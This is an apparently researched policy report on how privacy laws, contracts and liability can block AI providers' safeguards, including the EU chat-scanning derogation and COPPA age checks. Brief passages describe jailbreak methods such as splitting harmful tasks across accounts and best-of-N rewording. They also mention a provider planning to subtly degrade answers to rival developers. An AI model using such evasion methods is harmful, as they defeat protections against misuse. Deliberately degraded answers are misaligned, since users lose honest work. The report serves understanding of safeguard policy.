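# How procedural and legal obligations can prevent AI developers from deploying safeguards

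## What safeguards an AI provider uses, and how a rule can stop them

Companies that sell access to artificial intelligence (AI) models use safeguards, which are measures to prevent or limit misuse of their services, or harm from those services. They test models before release, train them to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users type and what the models answer, keep records, close accounts and sometimes call the police. Laws, contracts and approval procedures can interfere with these safeguards. A blocking rule is a legal or contractual obligation that forbids, delays or deters a safeguard, even if the rule was written for another purpose, which often has little to do with AI. For example, a law written to protect the secrecy of telephone calls may also restrict a company that wants to search a month of chatbot logs for signs of an extortion campaign. Telephone companies, banks and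 online platforms faced the same conflict earlier, so much of the evidence comes from them.

### The path of a request

A user might ask a chatbot for a program that tries stolen passwords on a company's payroll server. The provider starts guarding against such requests before they arrive, through red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model produce harmful results so that the developer can fix the weakness. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did this with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, and also ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing found no universal jailbreak, a trick that bypasses the protections for any request. A developer can also limit who gets access to a model. In its report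 on the tests, Anthropic described one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners and lacks the relevant safeguards.

Developers add the next layer of safeguards during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by over 100 experts, describes how they leave some dangerous material out of the training data, use human ratings to steer the model's answers, and then attack the model themselves and train it on the attacks that worked. These protections are imperfect, and one recent initiative gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Union's code lists similar measures: filtering training data, changing a model's behaviour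 and releasing it in stages.

If the model might still write the password program, a classifier may catch the request. A classifier is a program that sorts content into classes, in this case permitted and harmful. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a prompt on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, an older, weaker model answers instead. Anthropic estimates that this happens in less than five percent of sessions, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*.

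An attacker can split a harmful task into harmless-looking prompts and spread them over several accounts, so a filter that checks one prompt at a time won't detect the attack. Providers therefore keep logs. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same request hundreds of times until one version gets through. Since June 2026, the company has kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days so that automated systems can analyse them together. A small group of approved reviewers can read a conversation only through a controlled path, for example after an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records every access.

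Suspending an account and warning the police are separate safeguards, and a provider can do one without the other. In June 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, closed an account over what it called violent activities but did not tell the police. Eight months later the account's owner committed a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote to the Canadian AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning", which was the company's threshold for a referral. The shooter had also opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public. O'Leary added that the company had since loosened its criteria and would refer the same account today.

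The last stage is repair, in which developers train against failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that they need specific examples of failure to do this, and the logs supply many of those examples. Developers rely on several imperfect layers of safeguards, a strategy that the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls defence-in-depth, but these layers depend on one another. A ban on keeping logs stops the provider from searching for patterns across accounts, and it also removes material the provider would have used to improve its filters.

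### Five ways to block a safeguard

The simplest way a rule can stop a safeguard is to forbid it. For example, a confidentiality law might make it an offence to open stored chats without the consent of everyone in them. A provider that suspected a customer of running an extortion scheme through its model could not then read the customer's chats to check without that consent.

Other rules require providers to serve users they would rather turn away. Suppose a legislature declares large chatbots to be common carriers, businesses that must serve everyone without unreasonable discrimination, and a court decides that suspicion is not a reasonable ground for refusing service. The provider could not then close the account of a man who repeatedly asks for software to track his former wife's phone. Draft contract terms under which a model "must not refuse" certain work similarly discourage providers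 from training the model to decline that work or using filters to block it.

A rule can also delay a safeguard without prohibiting it. For example, a hospital group's contract might require 60 days' notice before any change in the model's behaviour. If a new jailbreak spreads and the provider has a corrected filter two days later, the hospitals still have to wait two months to get it.

A rule can also block a safeguard by prescribing a single method. For example, a regulation might require providers to use only an official list of keywords to detect requests for malicious software. A provider's own classifier would catch paraphrases that the list misses, but using it would breach the regulation.

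The fifth way a rule can stop a safeguard is by exposing providers that use it to liability. If courts treated any provider that reviews chats as knowing everything in them, a company that screened chats and missed one threat in a thousand would be liable for that threat, while a competitor that never screened would not be. Lawyers would then advise against screening even though it is legal.

### Prohibition, doubt, cost and pretext

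When a firm explains that the law kept it from acting, four different situations may lie behind the statement.

Some laws do prohibit safeguards. A table in Kale, Portnoff and colleagues' *Position: Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) lists who may lawfully handle child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Police may possess it, train software on it and generate it. Reporting hotlines may possess it and train software on it, but not generate it. AI developers generally may not do any of these, apart from narrow exceptions for access and training. A developer therefore cannot red-team an image model for CSAM in the usual way, by trying to make the model produce it. A neutral lawyer can confirm this kind of prohibition from the text of the law, without asking what the developer wanted.

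Legal uncertainty is harder to establish, because it depends on what the firm could reasonably have believed. British companies have long hesitated to share customers' data about suspected fraud. In *Data protection is not an excuse when tackling scams and fraud* (2024), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, said the law permits such sharing if firms do it responsibly, fairly and proportionately. Some doubt remains, because "proportionate" is a matter of judgement and the ICO promised only to take responsible conduct into account if something went wrong.

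To a compliance department, added cost or delay looks like a prohibition. Many business customers buy AI under zero data retention, a promise that the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing them. Anthropic's 30-day logs conflicted with that promise. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that regulated customers objected because a company that adds a new holder of its data must notify its own clients, amend contracts and audit the storage. OpenAI had the same kind of customers but chose a different design, which it previewed in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Software looks for patterns across requests while the content stays in storage the customer controls or is encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI's staff receive only a narrow signal about the type of risk. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention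 safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared the two approaches in August. Anthropic then announced a design that keeps the logs in the customer's own cloud account.

So the customers' obligations made monitoring across requests slower and more expensive but did not rule it out, and the delay weakened protection. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that in November 2026, while the new system was still being phased in, eligible customers could temporarily use the powerful models with no data retention. Real-time classifiers still covered that traffic, but the provider went without the window of stored data it considered necessary for finding attacks spread over many requests.

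The law is a pretext when a firm uses it as an excuse not to do something it did not want to do anyway. In fraud prevention, a firm may have a motive to avoid sharing data, because sharing costs money and may help a competitor. Macfarlanes' *Data protection is not an excuse*, a law firm's commentary on the ICO's statement, observes that businesses face no material punishment for declining to share, even where sharing might prevent a crime. A motive does not prove pretext. Legal advice and internal messages from the time of the decision would be better evidence. It would also count against a firm if it used the same data freely for advertising, or if it still did nothing after a regulator had removed the legal doubt. When the law changes, as it did when the EU's temporary permission to scan private messages lapsed, outsiders can compare what firms did before and after.

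Whether a firm asks for clear rules is another clue to whether its complaints of legal uncertainty are sincere. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that uncertainty lowers the payoff of a company that is trying to comply, so large, well-advised corporations lobby for clear rules and will even accept less favourable ones to get them. On this reasoning, a large provider that complains of uncertainty for years but never asks the regulator for an answer looks less sincere. The same silence from a start-up without a legal department is little evidence of insincerity.

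Some failures to act involve no blocking rule. The version of Canada's privacy statute published by the Government of Canada (2004) lets a company disclose personal information without consent to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. A lawyer might have doubted in June 2025 that the Tumbler Ridge account amounted to an emergency, but O'Leary's letter does not cite a statute as the obstacle. OpenAI applied its own threshold, which it explained partly by citing its users' privacy.

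### What the rules protect

That concern for privacy deserves weight. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* quotes Michael Geist, a University of Ottawa law professor, who would not want Google to monitor and report on everyone's email and sees no great difference with a chatbot. Logs that help a provider find an extortionist also contain other people's medical questions and legal secrets. Anthropic's bank and law-firm customers wanted their own staff to review flagged conversations because strict rules govern who may see privileged or non-public material. Providers have also misjudged privacy before. In the *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*, the commissioner found a complaint about ChatGPT well founded, and OpenAI agreed to significantly limit the personal information it uses to train new models.

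Rules on equal access and competition can be defended in a similar way. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it planned to subtly degrade the model's answers to prompts that seemed aimed at developing rival frontier models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* records the outcry among researchers. A company may sincerely regard such a limit as a safeguard, while its competitors may just as reasonably see it as a dominant supplier handicapping them. A law that stops a provider from treating customers unequally would block some useful suspensions as well as some abuses, and legislators can rarely tell the two apart in advance.

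### The firm's calculation

Uncertainty can stop a safeguard even when the firm would probably win in court. Let *b* be the yearly benefit of the safeguard to the firm, *c* its running cost, *q* the chance that a regulator or court finds the firm in breach, and *F* the penalty. A firm that cares only about expected profit deploys the safeguard when

*b* > *c* + *q* × *F*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewing 30 days of logs brings a provider $3 million a year in avoided fraud and a better reputation, and costs $1 million. The penalty for an unlawful review is $100 million. The safeguard pays as long as *q*, the probability of the penalty, stays below 2 percent, because (3 − 1)/100 = 0.02. If the firm's lawyers put the probability at 3 percent, the expected penalty is $3 million and the total cost is $4 million, so the firm drops the plan even though its lawyers think there is a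 97 percent chance of no penalty.

*q* is the chance that an authority takes up the matter multiplied by the chance that the decision then goes against the firm. A clear ban that officials enforce in 3 cases out of 100 gives a *q* of 3 percent. So does an unclear rule with a 30 percent chance of investigation and a 10 percent chance of losing once investigated, and the firm behaves the same way in both cases. Guidance from the regulator can help only in the second case, because a clear ban leaves no doubt to remove.

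Suppose the log review would also have prevented $40 million in losses to outsiders, such as the employees whose pay the password thief diverts. The inequality leaves out this $40 million because the outsiders are not customers and do not pay the provider. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the general point that AI developers bear only part of the potential cost of their systems' risks. Some of the cost to others comes back to developers as bad publicity, and *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, calls reputational risk a key motivator where regulation is unsettled. In this example, the safeguard would again be worth deploying if the firm had to pay slightly more than one-fortieth of the outsiders' losses whenever it failed to act.

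Firms can also use a partial safeguard. For example, the provider could review only seven days of logs, which would catch less but be easier to defend in court.

| Illustrative figures, $ million a year | 30 days of logs | 7 days of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the firm (*b*) | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Running cost (*c*) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Expected penalty (*q* × 100) | 3.0 (*q* = 3%) | 0.5 (*q* = 0.5%) |
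| **Result for the firm** | **−1.0** | **+0.3** |
| Harm to outsiders prevented | 40 | 10 |
| Users' loss of privacy | 5 | 2 |
| **Result for everyone, penalty left out** | **+37.0** | **+8.8** |

The firm picks seven days, although 30 days would be better overall, even after subtracting the loss of privacy. The last row leaves out the penalty because it only moves money from the firm to the state. If the figure for lost privacy were large enough, the firm's cautious choice of seven days would be better overall.

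*Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) gives a general model of this retreat. A firm chooses how far to go with conduct that benefits it and harms others, without knowing exactly where a court will set the limit. This uncertainty has two opposing effects. The firm may escape liability altogether, which encourages it to go too far. But acting more cautiously also lowers its chance of having to pay, which encourages it to do less than the law allows. The second effect is strong when even a slight breach brings a large penalty. It disappears if a firm that exceeds the limit pays only for the extra harm beyond it. A provider that kept logs one day too long would then owe only for the harm from that day, and would have much less reason to cut its review to a week.

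*Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen* (Lang, 2016) shows that legal uncertainty can raise welfare, because it deters firms that gain little from a borderline act but not firms that gain a lot. However, its model covers acts that harm outsiders, such as restrictive sales agreements. A log review does harm users' privacy, but its main effect on outsiders may well be to protect them. If so, a safeguard can be valuable even when the firm gains little from it, and legal uncertainty deters firms from using safeguards that mostly benefit others.

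## Confidentiality rules and the scanning of private messages

The EU adopted its ePrivacy Directive in 2002, mainly with telephone and internet access companies in mind. Article 5(1) requires member states to forbid anyone except the users from listening to, storing or otherwise intercepting communications without those users' consent. Article 6(1) protects traffic data, such as who contacted whom and when. Under Article 15(1), a member state may pass a law that restricts these rights in order to prevent or investigate crime, but a company cannot make such an exception for itself.

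For eighteen years, the ePrivacy Directive's confidentiality rule did not apply to Messenger or Gmail. The Directive covers "electronic communications services", a term whose definition it took from a separate telecoms law. The introductory paragraphs of the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026) explain that the EU replaced that law with a new code, whose definition includes messaging, internet calls and web-based email. The change took effect on 21 December 2020 and extended the confidentiality rule to these services without altering its wording. Before then, a provider that searched messages for child abuse had to satisfy only the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general privacy law, which allows some processing without consent. Afterwards, it also needed the users' consent or a national law under Article 15(1), and not every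 country had passed one.

### What the software examines

Providers look for child sexual abuse in messages in three ways, which differ considerably in how intrusive they are. The least intrusive is hash matching. Software computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each image and compares it with a database of hashes of images that analysts have already verified as CSAM. A family's holiday photograph matches nothing in the database, and the provider learns nothing more about it. However, hash matching cannot find an image that nobody has catalogued.

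Classifiers can detect new abuse images by estimating from learned patterns whether a picture shows abuse. They therefore have to analyse the content of every picture, including a parent's innocent snapshot of a child in the bath. Training them also requires examples of abuse images, which criminal law lets few organisations hold.

Grooming detection intrudes most on private messages because it processes conversations. Grooming is an adult's attempt to win a child's trust for sexual purposes. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) describes how the software rates a conversation on several characteristics, combines the ratings into a probability and sends suspicious cases to a human moderator. At Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, moderators confirmed grooming in 87 of every 100 conversations the software had flagged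 for it. In the other 13, a moderator had read a private conversation that was not grooming.

Published error rates are hard to compare because they use different denominators. The Commission cites an estimate that PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash-matching tool, wrongly matches at most one image in 50 billion. Google's reviewers rejected 18 of the 1,576 items that its hash matching flagged in 2023, or about 1 percent. Both figures can be right, since the first counts errors per image scanned and the second counts errors per item flagged.

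The difference matters most for classifiers. The Commission mentions one from Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as CSAM. Suppose someone ran a classifier with Thorn's error rate over the same traffic. The number of innocent items flagged would be roughly

9,600,000,000 × 0.001 = 9,600,000.

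Even if the classifier caught all 26,000 real cases, fewer than three in a thousand of its alarms would be correct. Hash matching at the quoted rate would produce, on average, less than one false match on the same traffic. To reduce false alarms, a sensible provider would raise the classifier's threshold or run it only on suspicious accounts, but it would then miss more abuse. An AI company that screens every prompt for a rare crime faces the same tradeoff between false alarms and missed cases.

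### The first gap, the derogation and the second gap

According to the BBC's *Facebook child abuse detection hit by new EU rules*, the Council, which represents member states' governments, warned in October 2020 that providers would have to stop scanning unless legislators acted by 21 December. A parliamentary committee approved a temporary exception on 7 December, but Parliament and the Council could not agree on a text before the year's talks ended.

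EU legislators agreed on Regulation 2021/1232 in spring 2021, and it took effect on 2 August. The regulation is a derogation, a provision that suspends a legal rule for a stated purpose. It suspended Articles 5(1) and 6(1) of the ePrivacy Directive for providers that chose to scan for child sexual abuse, but did not require them to scan. Providers still had to justify the processing under the GDPR, so the derogation removed one of two legal obstacles. It was due to last three years while legislators worked on a permanent law, which the Commission proposed in May 2022. That law was still unfinished in 2024, so legislators extended the derogation to 3 April 2026.

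In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the derogation for two years on the same terms. Parliament wanted a narrower and shorter extension, and on 11 March 2026 it passed amendments by 458 votes to 103. According to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026), the amendments would have allowed general scanning only for known material. Providers could have scanned for new images or grooming only in targeted cases, after a concrete report from a user, a trusted reporter or a competent body. The amendments would also have excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, and ended the derogation in August 2027.

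The restriction to known material would have mattered more in 2026 than in 2021. An image that someone has just generated with AI is in no database, and the Commission's report cites a rise in NCMEC reports involving generative AI from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. (NCMEC is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.)

The Council backed the Commission's proposed two-year extension without amendment. Parliament insisted on narrowing it, and the Council refused. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026) dates the impasse to 16 March. Ten days later Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). The derogation expired on 3 April.

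The derogation came back through what Stan (2026), in *EU Parliament revives child-abuse scanning bill*, calls a rare procedure. The Council adopted its own version on 2 July, which sent the file to a second reading in Parliament. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) explains that members at that stage need an absolute majority, then 360 votes, to reject or amend the Council's text. The 311 votes that stopped the extension in March would therefore not have been enough in July. Members did reach a majority for one change, which was to exclude encrypted messages. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported on 23 July that the member states had accepted it. The restored derogation runs from 31 July 2026 to 3 April 2028.

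The new text still allows general scanning for unknown images and grooming, under certain conditions. Software that scans text may detect suspicious patterns but must not be able to deduce what the messages are about. A person must confirm any new image or suspected grooming before the provider reports it. Providers must consult a data protection authority about each technology, tell users that they rely on the derogation, and delete the data within 12 months of identifying a suspicion. The encryption clause applies to messages to which encryption "is, has been or will be applied", so the derogation does not seem to cover software that checks a picture on the phone before encrypting it.

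### What the 58 percent counts

Nearly every account of the first gap cites a 58 percent fall in reports over 18 weeks. The figure comes from NCMEC (2022), which receives reports from technology companies through its CyberTipline and passes them to police forces around the world. Compared with the weeks before 21 December 2020, EU-related reports fell by 46 percent over the first three weeks, 51 percent over six and 58 percent over 18. The 18 weeks ended in late April 2021, although people often call this the 2020 drop. NCMEC blamed the legal gap but acknowledged that other factors may affect the numbers.

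The number of reports is not the number of cases of abuse, because a report may contain one file or many, and several reports may concern the same picture as it spreads. The BBC probably confused reports with files when it wrote that NCMEC had received more than 52 million reports in the first nine months of 2020, since NCMEC's total for the whole year is 21.8 million reports containing 65.5 million files.

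File counts over several years give a better idea of the law's effect. The first two rows below come from NCMEC, and the rest come from the European Commission's report, which uses NCMEC's data.

| Year | Files in EU-related reports (millions) | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.27 | GDPR alone until 20 December |
| 2021 | 1.78 | No derogation until 2 August |
| 2022 | 5.24 | Derogation in force |
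| 2023 | 3.44 | Derogation in force |
| 2024 | 2.65 | Derogation in force |

The fall in 2021 and the rebound in 2022 fit NCMEC's explanation well. Worldwide reports rose by 35 percent in 2021, so a general decline in reporting cannot explain the drop in Europe. But the recovery was slow. NCMEC's *Briefly* notes that EU reports stayed low to the end of 2021, months after the derogation took effect.

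The last three rows show why such numbers need to be read with caution, since the count halved between 2022 and 2024 even though the legal permission was in place throughout. Encryption is probably part of the reason. The NZ Herald reports that incidents worldwide fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 29.2 million in 2024, mostly at Facebook, and that NCMEC thought the most likely cause was Facebook's introduction of end-to-end encryption. A provider reports only what it can see, so reports can fall while abuse continues unchanged. Reports of grooming in the EU rose from about 7,700 in 2022 to 106,000 in 2024, which could reflect more grooming, better detection or both.

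Estimates of how many reports are useful also differ. A spokesperson for the Swiss federal police said that just under ten percent of about 9,000 reports in a year were criminally relevant. NCMEC's analysts reviewed the images and videos in every report sent to Switzerland in 2020 and estimated that at least 63 percent of the image-based reports contained graphic abuse material.

Before the second gap, Germany's federal police, the BKA, predicted a drastic fall in reports. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations* describes a similar fear at Europol, the EU's police agency. According to Meister (2026), *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, the BKA went on receiving over 10,000 reports a month from NCMEC. The number fell slightly, but it had always fluctuated, and the BKA said it could not so far establish a concrete link with the gap. Just over half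 of the reports were relevant to criminal law.

These figures cover one country and less than three months. They also include reports from public posts and other services that the Directive's rule on messages never covered. Still, a drop as large as the one in early 2021 would probably have shown up in them. The most likely reason there was no such drop is that the large firms kept scanning this time.

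### Same directive, different conduct

In December 2020 Facebook treated the Directive as a ban and switched off some of its tools for detecting child abuse material in private messages in the EU. Salla (2020), writing for the company in *Changes to Facebook Messaging Services in Europe*, said the Directive "prohibits" messaging services from using data to detect such material. The overwhelming majority of EU-related reports came from Facebook, so its decision alone could account for most of the fall that NCMEC measured.

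Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Roblox and Yubo continued scanning, and Snap said the next day that it would too. In a joint statement, the five firms cited "significant ambiguity" in the law and called continuing the only responsible approach.

When the derogation lapsed in April 2026, the Directive's confidentiality rule was the same as in 2020, but Meta, Facebook's parent company, responded differently this time. Manaud reports in *Four internet giants will continue to voluntarily detect child sexual abuse material* that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced on 4 April that they would keep scanning. Three days later, the European Commission declined to comment on whether this was legal, but said that child protection should not depend on "autonomous business decisions by companies".

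Child-protection organisations disagree about whether the law prohibited voluntary detection during the gaps in the derogation. On the day of the 2026 lapse, NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* said platforms were "no longer able" to detect abuse material voluntarily, and called this a prohibition. *EU Failure on Child Safety*, from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds and removes abuse images, says detection is "not explicitly prohibited" without the derogation, but that companies lack clarity about whether and how they may do it. However, the same page links to an article by the IWF's technology chief headlined "Europe is about to make it illegal to protect children online".

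The text of the Directive is better read as prohibiting scanning for child abuse, though no court settled the matter during either gap. The IWF is right that no article mentions such scanning, but Article 5(1) forbids surveillance of messages in general terms, and a general ban does not need to name each thing it covers. This reading also fits the recitals of the 2026 regulation, under which providers could no longer rely on the GDPR to continue scanning without a national law or a derogation. Meister reports that the firms turned instead to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and to their own terms of service. Neither looks like a solid legal basis. The Digital Services Act expressly leaves the ePrivacy Directive in force. Clicking through one company's terms is doubtful evidence that a sender consents, and even weaker evidence that a recipient who uses another email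 provider does.

In 2026, then, the firms faced something close to a prohibition, with little sign that anyone would enforce it. A firm taken to court may have had a high chance of losing, but it was unlikely to be taken there. Six companies had already scanned through the first gap, and the Commission's refusal to comment hardly suggested that a crackdown was coming. Meta also had less at stake than in 2020, because many of its messages were now encrypted and could not be scanned. The number of items it identified as CSAM from EU users fell from 3.6 million in 2023 to 1.5 million in 2024.

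This does not show that Facebook's explanation in 2020 was a pretext. The company disrupted some of its other features, such as polls, to comply with the same rules, and it publicly asked for a legal change that would let it resume scanning. Its size may have made it the most likely target for regulators, but smaller firms have other reasons to be careful. Before the second lapse, the law firm Freshfields predicted in its advice to providers, *An Uncertain Path Forward* (2026), that some would curtail or suspend detection. Nobody has published figures on how many did.

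### The case against general scanning

The objection to scanning is that a provider searches everyone's messages, including those of people who have done nothing wrong, to find a few thousand offenders. The 2026 regulation acknowledges that this interferes with the privacy of all users, even when the provider acts voluntarily, and states that the firms' earlier practice cannot justify the interference.

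The European Data Protection Supervisor, which advises the EU's institutions on privacy, also said in its November 2020 opinion on the first derogation that the law would set a precedent for other schemes in which private companies search communications for the police. It said legislators should therefore not pass the law, even temporarily, without strong safeguards. In 2022 the Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, gave a joint opinion on the proposed permanent law, which at that time would have made scanning compulsory under official orders. They considered the tools for detecting unknown images and grooming too error-prone and intrusive, and wanted grooming detection removed from the proposal. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-liberties groups, argues that authorities should search only the communications of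 people under individual suspicion, with a judge's approval.

False alarms harm people. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) describes how the BKA accused a hosting company of spreading child pornography over two legal YouTube videos, evidently without anyone having watched them. The BKA admitted the mistake after journalists asked about it. Companies' own figures may understate their errors. Meta calculated an error ratio of 0.32 percent for 2023 by dividing the 11,600 decisions it reversed after appeals by 3.6 million items, a method that treats every decision users did not appeal as correct.

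Defenders of scanning reply that no person sees a message unless the software flags it. The IWF compares its preferred method, which checks files before upload, with ordinary malware detection. Survivors quoted by NCMEC point out that the children in the pictures also have a right to privacy, and that many of them never used the platform. These are good answers to the complaint that employees read everyone's mail. The IWF responds less convincingly to the fear that governments will turn the tools against critics. It says the law limits the tools to detecting child abuse, but a later parliament could change that law.

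It is still unclear whether the benefits of scanning justify the intrusion, partly because the firms and governments that hold the evidence have not supplied enough of it. The Commission had too little data to give a definitive answer, although it saw no sign that the derogation was disproportionate and credited voluntary reporting with helping to identify thousands of children. Providers did not tell it whether they used the least intrusive technology or had carried out the privacy assessments that the derogation required. Such conditions protect users only if someone checks that firms meet them, and after four years nobody could say whether they had.

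The negotiators on the permanent law have moved towards the critics on compulsory scanning. The Council dropped it in late 2025 and now wants to make voluntary scanning permanent. Parliament prefers compulsory scanning confined to suspects, according to *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026). Parliament's version would interfere with far fewer people, but it would stop providers from looking for abuse by people who are not yet suspects.

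### Conversations with a chatbot

The Directive's rule on messages probably does not cover an ordinary chatbot conversation. The 2018 telecoms code defines an interpersonal communications service as one that enables a direct, interactive exchange between a finite number of persons, who choose the recipients. A user who asks a model for a recipe is exchanging information with software, and the company running it is not carrying a message to anyone else. On this reading, an AI provider that searches its logs for an extortion campaign must comply with the GDPR but does not need a derogation from the Directive.

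The answer changes when the AI is part of a conversation between people. If three colleagues add an assistant to their group chat, their messages to one another are communications between persons, and the provider of the chat service falls under the Directive. The same is true of an assistant that summarises email. A company that also offers a standalone chatbot may therefore have to monitor for misuse under two sets of rules. The existing derogation would cover only searches for child sexual abuse, not for fraud or plans to attack a school.

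American wiretap law, by contrast, distinguishes between companies that are parties to a conversation and outsiders who listen in. Under the federal Wiretap Act, one party's consent is generally enough. A provider that runs its own chatbot can argue that it is a party to the conversation and therefore isn't eavesdropping. The argument is weaker for a company that supplies AI to another business. California's Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 lets people sue outsiders who listen in without everyone's consent, with damages of $5,000 per violation. Lawyers have used it against chat and call software.

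Federal courts divided over such claims in 2025. In *Ambriz v. Google*, customers of Verizon, Hulu and other firms complained that Google's AI had transcribed and analysed their calls to customer service. A district court in California refused to dismiss the case in February, reasoning that Google counted as an outsider because it was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its models, whether or not it did so. In August another judge of the same court let a similar claim proceed in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, about an AI system that took telephone orders for pizza restaurants. But in July the Ninth Circuit court of appeals ruled for the defendant in *Gutierrez v. Converse*, about a shoe company's website chat that ran on another firm's software, finding that the plaintiff had no evidence of anyone reading the messages in transit.

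None of the three cases concerned monitoring for misuse, and the two AI rulings decided only that the claims could go forward. Yet the reasoning in *Ambriz* creates a problem for safeguards, because a supplier that keeps conversations to train a better misuse classifier is using them for its own purpose and looks less like the client's tool than one that merely relays answers. Damages also accrue per violation, so 10,000 monitored conversations could in principle cost $50 million. A clear notice at the start of the chat removes much of the risk, because the California law applies only where consent is missing, and only one person needs to consent in a conversation with a chatbot.

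## Rules on collecting, keeping and deleting user data

Even when a company may lawfully read a conversation, privacy laws limit what data it may collect, what it may use the data for, how long it may keep the data and whom it may share the data with. These limits protect people from the company itself and from anyone who steals its files, but they also block safeguards that need the restricted data. For example, a chatbot provider cannot give a ten-year-old a safer version of its product without learning that the user is a child.

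### Checking a child's age

The US Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998. It applies to commercial websites and online services that are directed to children under 13, or whose operators know they are collecting personal information from a child under that age. Operators must notify the child's parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting the information.

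A service can violate the requirement by trying to find out which of its users are children. It can ask for a date of birth, but a child can enter a false one. A more reliable check might estimate the user's age from a selfie, which is itself personal information. If the user turns out to be eleven, the service has collected a child's data without a parent's consent. It could not have asked the parent first, because it did not know before the check that the user was a child. The law firm Pillsbury calls this "somewhat paradoxical", since tools designed to protect children could trigger duties under COPPA.

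A successful age check also brings new obligations. A general-audience service that learns a user is eleven has "actual knowledge" under COPPA and must handle that user's data as the law requires. A service that never checks can more easily say it did not know. Julie Dawson of Yoti, a company that sells age checks, calls this the "actual knowledge" paradox in IAPP's *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices*.

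On 25 February 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, tried to remove the first obstacle through enforcement discretion, a regulator's announced decision not to act against certain technical breaches (Cooley, *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy to Incentivize Use of Age Verification*, 2026). In its *COPPA* policy statement, the FTC promises not to bring a case under its COPPA rule against a service that collects personal information without a parent's prior consent in order to determine a user's age. The promise covers identity checks, estimates from a face and inferences from a user's behaviour.

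The FTC attached conditions to its promise. The service may use the information only to determine age and must delete it promptly afterwards. It must keep the information secure, describe the collection clearly in its privacy policy and take reasonable steps to establish that the method is likely to be accurate. Before passing the information to another company, it must take reasonable steps to confirm that the company can protect it, including getting written assurances. It must also comply with the rest of the COPPA rule. The promise doesn't help services aimed primarily at children, because they must treat every user as a child anyway.

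The FTC's statement helps companies that wanted to check ages but feared that doing so would technically break the rules, though it does less for companies that preferred not to know their users' ages. IAPP reports the criticism that age checks increase a company's legal exposure, and the FTC's text supports it. The statement excuses collecting the selfie, but a company that learns from it that a user is a child must still obtain parental consent for the child's other data or keep the child out, and both cost money.

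Companies also cannot fully rely on the promise, because it creates no rights and the FTC can withdraw it or still bring individual cases. State attorneys general can sue under COPPA too, and the promise does not bind them. The FTC plans to review the COPPA rule itself, which would give companies more legal certainty.

The deletion condition also makes age-estimation software harder to test. To learn whether its software mistakes twelve-year-olds for adults, a company needs pictures of twelve-year-olds whose ages it knows. A service that promptly deletes every selfie cannot go back to the ones it misjudged, so it or its supplier would have to recruit test subjects with their parents' consent. That is slower, but the delay seems reasonable, because the alternative is a permanent collection of the faces of children and of all the adults who had to prove their age.

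### Suicide warnings as health data

In 2017, Facebook began using software to look for users at risk of suicide. According to *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (Rosen, 2017), the software examined posts and live videos, along with comments such as "Are you ok?", and sent worrying cases to human reviewers, who could offer the user support or, in serious cases, alert emergency services. In one month, the detection efforts had led first responders to make over 100 welfare checks. Facebook was extending the system beyond the United States, "except in the EU at present".

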